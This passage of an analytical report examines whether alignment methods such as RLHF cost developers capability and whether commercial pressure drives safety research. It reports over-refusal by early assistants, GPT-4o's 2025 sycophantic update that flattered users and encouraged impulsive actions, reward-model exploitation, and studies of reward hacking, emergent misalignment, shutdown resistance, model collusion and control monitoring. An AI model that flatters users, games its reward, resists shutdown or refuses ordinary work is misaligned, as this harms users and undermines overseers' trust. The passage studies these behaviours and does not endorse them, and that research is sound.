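In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) argued that competition has already produced much of what AE Studio hoped for. Someone at a panel discussion had told him that AI companies might skimp on testing to release models sooner. He responded in the article that the pressure to release models had also given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools.

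His main example was Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to make it deceive, flatter, help with misuse or sabotage its task. A separate model scores the conversation. Jan Leike, who by then led alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers could try changes and keep the ones that improved the score. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as the models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress.

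Alignment improved by this measure while competition was strong, but the scores do not show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart himself noted that xAI was "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. The difference might come from the companies' leaders or staff, or from how much each company invested in alignment research. If automated testing made it cheaper to find and correct misbehaviour, the example supports the view that researchers should make safety cheap, whatever part competition played. A model improved against a test score may also get better at the situations in the test without improving as much elsewhere. Leike acknowledged that the metric was imperfect.

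Rinehart relied on Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, which argued that people often learn what is safe only by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this account, each correction makes the next one faster, and stopping development would also stop the learning. The argument is strong for visible errors that society can recover from, but weaker for failures that nobody detects until it is too late to correct them. Rinehart conceded that the trend might not continue as models become much more capable, and left open whether testing could keep pace.

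*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, also reports that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but its judgement is less hopeful. In the author's view, the improvement has not been enough, because people now use the models for tasks where mistakes matter more. The models still have problems with dishonesty, deliberate attacks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The graphs show the author's intuitions rather than measurements.

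The author's best news is that developers can supervise models cheaply by having other models monitor them. Alignment might have stopped improving once people could no longer check enough of what models do to make them safe by human supervision alone. It has kept improving because monitoring by models works, and it works because the models have shown little sign of scheming or colluding with each other. If that changed, the author warned, even measuring how aligned the models are would become hard. Even a very valuable cheap method can thus lose much of its value if an assumption behind it fails.

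### When only careful developers pay

Costly methods may also do harm if only some developers adopt them, according to the EA Forum essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The essay assumes that companies with more capable AI also improve it faster, that higher safety standards slow a company down, that careless companies are more dangerous than careful ones, and that without strong advocacy and policy work the careful companies will adopt more of the standards that safety researchers propose. On these assumptions, new research on costly safeguards would slow the careful companies and leave the careless ones in the lead. Investors would then back the leaders, whose better models would help them improve further.

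How serious this effect is depends on how much the safeguard slows development. Suppose two developers start with equally capable models, and the careless one's models improve by 10% a month on some measure of capability. If a safeguard slows the careful developer to 8% a month, the careless one will be about 55% ahead after two years. If the safeguard slows the careful developer only to 9.8%, the gap will be less than 5%. A safeguard that improved the product would put the careful developer ahead and give the careless one a reason to adopt it too. These figures leave out the essay's claim that being ahead helps a developer improve faster, which would widen the larger gap further.

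The essay calls for more spending on advocacy and policy, so that governments enforce the same safety standards on every company. The author did not conclude that researchers should make safety cheaper, but conceded that the argument would be weaker if research reduced the computation that safety testing requires. Cheap methods and enforced standards both remove the same disadvantage, and they work well together because companies have less reason to resist or evade a rule that costs them little.

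The author considered the second assumption, that higher standards slow a company down, perhaps the weakest. Safety testing takes computation, and a company that fails its own tests may have to retrain its model. Careful companies may also lose business. The author's example was that the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But a careless company might lose time to serious failures, or lose business customers who worry about data leaks. The author also acknowledged that the top companies had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the predicted gap had not yet appeared.

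Even if the gap does appear, a costly safeguard may still reduce total risk, because making the careful developer's own models safer could outweigh the effect of giving a careless developer a larger lead. For example, the safeguard might lower the chance that the careful developer causes a disaster from 4% to 2% and raise the chance for the careless one from 10% to 11%. The argument shows that uneven adoption causes harm that researchers often overlook, and that this harm is smaller for cheap methods. It gives no reason to think that costly safeguards usually do more harm than good.

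### What the view has to show

A safety method protects nobody if it goes unused, but even a widely used method may not protect anyone from the most serious risks. Supporters of cheap methods therefore need evidence that these methods reduce such risks, which customer satisfaction does not provide. *when is ai safety research harmful*, another essay on the EA Forum, describes how a method that improves the product could make things worse. Safety research helps AI systems do what people want, which makes companies more likely to deploy them. If safety is very hard to achieve, many systems that seem safe enough to deploy will be unsafe. The danger is smaller if failures start mild and worsen gradually, because developers then have time to respond.

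*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes comparing how much a technique improves the chance of a good outcome with how much it speeds up AI development. On this view, RLHF is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and the author criticizes it for helping alignment too little relative to how much it advances capabilities. A method with a negative alignment tax may therefore still not be worth developing.

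The view also needs evidence that research makes costs fall. A new adoption is not enough, as the example of method D showed, and a fall in cost may have another cause. For instance, a developer can make a method cheaper by weakening it, such as by applying it to fewer requests. The clearest evidence would be a method that was once too costly, whose cost fell because of a particular research result, and which still protects people as well as it did before. OpenAI's change to RLHF comes close, but the company had already been working towards using RLHF in its products, and the loss it reduced was modest. The methods that matter most to the dispute are those that developers have rejected as too costly.

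## What RLHF shows about a method that improved the product

People who regard the adopted methods as a biased sample point out that developers started using RLHF because it made a better product. People who want methods that cost developers little reply that this is how safety methods spread. RLHF supports the second view only if it cost little and the better product was also safer.

### What the early measurements found

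Askell and colleagues tested a prompt made of example conversations, which made small models worse but did little harm to large ones. Their seven models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion, did noticeably better on two sets of Python exercises with the prompt than without it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size. That loss may not mean much, because changing the format of the test moved the scores far more than the prompt did. When the models continued toxic text, the prompt reduced the toxicity of the output more in larger models. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still make models perform worse.

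The next year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of RLHF itself on models of the same sizes, using seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the questions came without worked examples, the small models lost accuracy after RLHF, which the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'", while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia quiz. When the questions came with worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's capabilities with "an almost-categorical no".

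They also applied RLHF to models that specialised in Python, using feedback that contained almost no code. The large models became better at programming, perhaps because they followed instructions better in general. The gain was modest, and putting a couple of code examples before each request worked slightly better.

The difference between small and large models may partly reflect how the experiment was done. Bai and colleagues collected nearly all their feedback on answers written by models with 52 billion parameters, so the feedback may have suited large models best. Their multiple-choice format also tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. Size probably matters, but the experiment doesn't establish how large a model must be before RLHF improves its scores instead of lowering them.

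Ouyang and colleagues reported how much computation RLHF used, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, training on the contractors' demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is 1.8% of the pretraining computation.

The losses on benchmarks were harder to remove. After Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but it still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation from French. They also tried a simpler fix, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

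### A tax that grows with the reward

Bai and colleagues reported one result for each size of model, but a developer can run RLHF for a shorter or longer time. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues tracked a model's abilities as RLHF went on. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on example conversations, then aligned it with the feedback that Bai and colleagues had collected. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the model on those answers and repeated the process.

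As the reward rose, the model's reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Its common sense improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared the model with the version already trained on the example conversations, so the losses came from the reward training alone.

They then compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters, and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some of the reward. The best compromise was also very simple. Lin and colleagues averaged the model from before the reward training, θ₀, with the model from after it, θ:

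(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

α ranges from 0, which gives the old model, to 1, which gives the fully aligned one. At α = 0.5, every parameter lies halfway between the two. Using different values of α for different layers improved the compromise further, including on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Further training on pretraining text, the kind of remedy Ouyang and colleagues had used, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues suspected that the sample of pretraining text was too small, since even four times as much text as they had used for RLHF covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

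These results do not contradict those of Bai and colleagues, because both models were below the size at which they found a gain. But the results make a single figure for "the tax of RLHF" less informative. If the first half of the possible gain in reward lowers a model's score on a translation test by 1 point and the second half lowers it by another 4, a developer that stops halfway can truthfully report a tax of 1 point, although aligning the model as far as the method allows would have meant a tax of 5. Developers choose where to stop, and a developer that cares mainly about its product will stop when further training no longer improves it.

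Researchers have continued to report losses from alignment training since then. The losses that Young discusses are mostly small. Researchers have also reported a safety tax in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters reward, and Bai and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one set of conversations, raters asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that training could steer the model away from it. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

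The two sets of preferences conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the helpful one. If the two goals were unrelated, each model should have been right about half the time on the other test, but each had learned to favour the wrong answer. This makes sense for a request to plan a robbery, where the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

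A single reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed comparisons, and larger reward models did this better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. This is the best evidence in the paper that part of the conflict between the two goals disappears as models grow, presumably because larger models are better at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one.

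The conflict also affected the finished assistants. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Refusing a request is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, while a useful answer is much harder to produce.

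The way Bai and colleagues had collected their data made over-refusal worse. Raters had picked the more harmful answer each time, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but saw few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, and planned to collect better harmlessness data later. The immediate remedy therefore shifted the balance back towards helpfulness, the quality that users notice most.

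Bai and colleagues also trained some assistants on the helpfulness comparisons alone. These were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while the assistants trained on both sets were still very helpful. AE Studio's critic had asked for a similar comparison, between a model that has learned to refuse and one that hasn't. The result suggests that learning to refuse does little to reduce a large model's helpfulness, at least in the judgement of hired raters. It does not show what refusals cost a company whose customers want something that the model refuses.

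### Which of the two drove adoption

The first adoption of RLHF did not depend on harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first when choosing between answers during training. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about".

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The safety results were weaker. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when they asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. They found no significant improvement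 on two tests of social bias.

OpenAI deployed this model, and most of its customers preferred it. Helpfulness was therefore enough to make a developer adopt RLHF. The model also became more truthful, which was a gain for both safety and the product, but it became better at following harmful instructions as well as harmless ones.

Harmlessness training may still have mattered to later adopters. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be more "user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public has an obvious interest in keeping it from insulting people. How much this interest mattered became part of a debate over whether RLHF research had done more harm than good.

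### The argument over Christiano's work

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In 2023 he published a defence of that work, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed part of it in a long exchange.

Christiano had never expected RLHF to solve alignment. He thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people judge an AI system's actions by their likely consequences and train the system on those judgements. He expected simple versions of this to fail when people cannot judge the consequences, or when a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Many proposals for handling these failures, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered that impractical, so he set out to show it could be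 done.

Critics say RLHF hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered more. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

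Another criticism is that RLHF covers up problems, because a model trained to avoid answers that look bad may still give answers that are bad in ways people cannot see. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he thought RLHF made such failures easier to study. Researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. He argued that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones.

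Habryka's objection concerned the first criticism. ChatGPT had recently become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had caused the equivalent of $10 billion of additional investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this was due to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have done the same work. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system, and he did not count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

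Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, whereas earlier models had mainly served developers, and to large improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. He had seen direct comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on demonstrations and a similar one trained by RLHF, and they suggested a real but modest difference. He also thought Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit for AI investment, which had many other causes, such as better models and chips.

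Habryka and Christiano turned out to be closer than they first seemed. Habryka was thinking of total annual investment of $200–500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that figure. They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does. He worried at least as much about the new companies entering the race.

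Published measurements address one part of this dispute, whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, which seems like more than a modest difference. In a different kind of test, Askell and colleagues found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees. But neither result shows how many customers OpenAI would have lost if it had used imitation instead. Christiano agreed that training on demonstrations was worse, but claimed that the difference did not account for ChatGPT's success.

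During the discussion, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that sometimes turned hostile to users. Habryka took up a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that, if so, RLHF had made the difference between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka accepted that this was plausible. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the case can't settle whether RLHF made that difference, but it does show why developers might want harmlessness training for commercial reasons. One participant suspected that RLHF was only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release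 a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers.

If that is right, part of harmlessness training also pays for itself. A developer benefits when its model does not abuse users or embarrass the company, so it will adopt training that prevents such behavior even if it would spend nothing on safety for its own sake.

The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway weakens both sides' arguments. If it is true, Christiano's work did little harm, but also less good than it seems, because the method would have arrived without him. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research both by saying that it would have happened anyway and by saying that it made a difference. Christiano answered that doing it early was valuable because work on the harder problems could start sooner. He conceded that he had misjudged the timing, because methods such as debate needed models about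 a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and used the time for work that suited small models.

Although Christiano defended RLHF, he denied that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. He thought each piece of research needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure. He favoured work such as making models reliable when even rare failures are unacceptable, and training them on tasks that human judges cannot easily assess. He valued RLHF for what it made possible for other researchers and did not list its commercial success as a reason, so his defence does not depend on treating adoption as progress.

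### Safety scores that follow capability

Christiano's distinction is hard to apply if tests of alignment also measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chatbot models a single score for general capability. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination, which served as the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical,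 and zero means that they are unrelated.

Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions. The correlation with general capability was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena and 78.7% for MT-Bench, and the correlations with training computation were almost the same, at 61.5% and 79.8%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench correlated with general capability about as strongly as most capability tests do with each other. Some of the best models without chatbot training scored higher on MT-Bench than many chatbots.

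Ren and colleagues concluded that a developer can raise these scores just by training a larger model. They also reported an argument that current alignment work reduces human values to preferences about business tasks such as code completion, summaries and copy editing, so that "alignment" means doing well at those tasks.

The correlations compare different models, so they do not rule out an effect of RLHF itself. Researchers can measure that effect by comparing the same model before and after training. InstructGPT showed that it can be large, since raters preferred its smallest version to a much larger GPT-3. But when a company reports only that its new model scores higher on preference tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the training improved or the model became more capable.

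Supporters of low-cost methods could cite these correlations as evidence that capable models become better aligned at no extra cost, but only for the kind of alignment that the tests measure. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench mostly measure helpfulness, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model responds to someone trying to cause harm. Ren and colleagues add that if the dangerous cases persist as models become more capable, these benchmarks must be missing them. They recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability, but note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

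### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The preferences that RLHF satisfies may be a poor guide to what is good for people. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a customer might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Their reward model similarly gave a much higher score to a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections than to a reply that admitted ignorance.

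Bai and colleagues tested whether training could exploit such mistakes. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the assistant and the other as an independent check. The two models' scores were similar at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model began to score the assistant higher than the second did. This suggests that the assistant was learning to produce what the first model in particular scored highly. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

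OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and saw by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

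OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

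Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it.

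By the measures available before release, the update improved the product at no cost to OpenAI, but it made the model less safe. OpenAI used the same general method that had made InstructGPT more useful and more truthful, and changing what the method rewarded was enough to change the result. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether RLHF has made a developer's models safer without knowing which signals the developer rewards and what else it tests.

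The quick withdrawal partly supports the view that commercial pressure encourages safety. OpenAI noticed the problem partly from users' reactions, and it had an obvious interest in removing a model that people found unsettling. But trial users had liked even this model, so a milder version of the problem might have been harder to notice. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials go well. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes have to hold back an update that its users like.

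## Which safety research developers pursue and which methods go unused

OpenAI adopted RLHF because it made a better product. The biased-sample view also includes the claim that most of the methods developers leave unused cost too much. Checking this requires knowing roughly what developers work on and why they leave other methods alone. Published research is the easiest evidence to collect, but it shows what a company studies better than what it uses.

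### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. A paper qualified if a company had published it on its website or if the first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the best-fitting of 11 categories. The table gives their count and the change they expected over the next few years.

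| Category | Papers | Share | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
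| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Enhancing human feedback covers RLHF and attempts to extend it to answers that people struggle to judge. Mechanistic interpretability tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand. Robustness work aims to keep a model behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs. Safety by design looks for alternatives to current machine learning that would give stronger reasons to expect safety. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a finished model. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it, much as biologists study mice. Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions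 between AI systems. Control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

Because companies keep some of their research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives a company might have to pursue each category. The first is reputation, since being known for safety attracts staff and customers, and a disaster involving a company's model would damage that reputation. The second is regulation, since some research helps a company comply with present or expected rules, such as a requirement that AI decisions be explainable. The third is usefulness, since some safety work also improves the product. RLHF did well on all three. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of a company's leaders and employees because they could not tell how these would affect the choice between categories, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

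They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Customers and journalists pay little attention to model organisms, and news of a deliberately misaligned model might alarm people. The results might also encourage regulation, and a court could more easily find a company negligent if its own researchers had shown how its products might fail. In multi-agent safety, it is hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together, so companies face less pressure from reputation and regulation. Safety by design is a long-term bet that would do little for current products, and it is hard to move away from deep learning without a well-researched replacement.

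Few of these reasons concern an alignment tax. Model organisms never reach customers, so they cannot make the product worse. Delaney and colleagues thought multi-agent safety would be valuable to companies as AI agents spread. They mentioned a likely loss of capability only for safety by design, because demonstrably safe systems may at first be simpler and less capable than others.

The better-studied categories don't fit a simple cost explanation either. Robustness work sometimes lowers a model's best performance by making it more cautious, but the companies published ten papers on it. Delaney and colleagues thought the tradeoff was often worthwhile because a more reliable model can be used in riskier settings. In their account, power-seeking research has the clearest tax, because much of the commercial value of AI agents may come from pursuing goals persistently, and a safety method that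 restrains this could make them worth less. The companies had still published three papers on power-seeking, more than on model organisms or multi-agent safety, where the tax was smaller or absent.

In 2024, companies' neglect of a method was therefore tied more closely to its lack of commercial benefit than to its cost. The evidence is thin, however, because Delaney and colleagues did not measure the cost of any method, and most of their categories contained three papers or fewer. Their finding also fits a modified version of the biased-sample view, in which companies choose research that benefits them and ignore both costly methods and those that merely bring no return.

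### What a count of papers leaves out

The number of papers on a safety method is a poor measure of its adoption, because a company can publish for years on a method that never affects its products, or run a safeguard on every request without writing a paper about it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists six outputs for safeguards that run alongside a model, such as misuse classifiers, and estimates that more than 100 people work on them full time. For sparse coding, a branch of interpretability, it lists 44 outputs and estimates 50 to 100 people. The estimates are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, but they suggest that the area with far fewer outputs has more people working on it.

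Delaney and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not count unpublished research or work that companies shared in forms other than papers. Their search relied partly on keywords in titles and missed some DeepMind work on how AI agents cooperate, so the figure of 0% for multi-agent safety understates what the company was doing. An error in their code had also left relevant papers out of the first version of the study. A category's total can also depend on one company. Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect its history and values more than any general commercial incentive.

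Later counts have covered more papers but measured slightly different things. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies: Microsoft, Meta and the three that Delaney and colleagues had studied. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before deployment. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes issues after deployment, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability for a model's errors.

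This pattern suggests that companies neglect present dangers as well as remote ones. Strauss and colleagues pointed to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 lawsuits over copyright. They thought companies had economic and reputational reasons not to study such problems thoroughly or publish what they found. If so, the damage that findings could do to a company discourages the research, and the usual measures of an alignment tax leave out that damage. Companies might also study these problems without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues cited reports that more findings were staying internal.

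In a smaller count, the blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from titles whether each of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The post describes counting every publication equally as the method's biggest fault. One reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that the count left out, so the fall may not be real. Another doubted that public data could show what share of research goes to safety, because companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable.

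### How the forecast has fared

Delaney and colleagues were wrong about model organisms, or at least about how unattractive companies would find them. They had allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue it against its commercial interest, and Anthropic did continue it. Arb Research's list of 2025 outputs includes an Anthropic evaluation of lie detectors on a varied set of dishonest models. It also includes a study by Nathan Hu and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. The study showed that training a model on documents about reward hacking induces reward hacking.

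Delaney and colleagues had not predicted that OpenAI would take up this kind of work. In 2025 researchers outside the leading companies reported "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as an antisocial task, misbehaves much more widely. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then investigated what inside a model controls this effect, which meant working with models that had the fault. Arb Research describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. The worries about publicity, regulation and liability that Delaney and colleagues described may still have been real, but they did not stop either company from publishing. The change was uneven, since Arb Research's selection of 14 DeepMind outputs from 2025 contains no paper obviously of this kind.

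The forecast for multi-agent safety seems to have held so far, although the evidence is weaker. DeepMind was the company most likely to prove it wrong, because it already had a team working on game theory and interacting agents. None of the 14 outputs is mainly about interactions between AI systems. They cover topics such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, testing models for stealth, and interpretability. However, Arb Research chose these outputs for their relevance to safety, and Delaney and colleagues had found that DeepMind's work on interacting agents was often not labeled as safety research, so the selection may have missed some of it.

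Research on safety by design has remained outside the companies. Arb Research lists government bodies, charities and an academic institute as funders of work on formally guaranteed systems, but no leading developer. It estimates that at most ten people work on "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a powerful system that predicts and explains but does not act on goals of its own. The wider field has also moved away from this kind of work. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on only a few papers (6 out of 34 would produce it), but the 2025 share is very small regardless.

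The four categories that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow a little have mostly grown. Control, which had no papers, now has a team at Anthropic and part of a team at DeepMind, and Arb Research lists 22 outputs on it from 2025, many of them from outside the companies. All three companies fund work on monitoring the chain of thought, which Delaney and colleagues had counted under honest AI. On power-seeking, Anthropic published a study of whether models might act as insider threats, and DeepMind examined why some models resist being shut down. Growth in unlearning is less clear, because Google is among its funders but none of the 14 DeepMind outputs is an unlearning paper.

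Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it to be promising. This happened with control, which Redwood Research and others developed before the companies took it up, and also with emergent misalignment. The pattern gives some support to the view that alignment research should aim at adoption, because outsiders' work influenced what developers studied. But studying a method costs a company much less than putting it into a product, so growth in research is weak evidence that companies will accept the cost of deploying the method.

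### Debate between models

Debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a system argue over a question and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides which has the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that the exchange would bring out what a judge needs to consider. Developers could then train a model on the judges' verdicts instead of the simple comparisons that RLHF uses.

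Debate might require only modest extra computation. Suppose it tripled the computation for the reinforcement learning stage, because the models write several rounds of argument for each verdict. For the largest InstructGPT model, that stage took about 1.6% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, so tripling it would raise the figure to about 4.9%. The increase would be proportionately larger for a developer that devotes more of its computation to reinforcement learning, and these figures exclude the judges' time. The multiple of three is made up, but even a much larger one would not obviously rule debate out.

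Immaturity better explains debate's absence from products. Delaney and colleagues judged debate too early in its development to help deployed systems, and called it speculative compared with RLHF. They expected companies to prefer techniques that would be useful sooner. Research on debate has continued, and in 2025 Geoffrey Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed a new form called prover-estimator debate. Other researchers tested whether debate helps weak models to supervise stronger ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), cites a 2025 sketch of such a case based on debate. None of this work reports a deployed model trained with debate.

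### Formal proofs of behaviour

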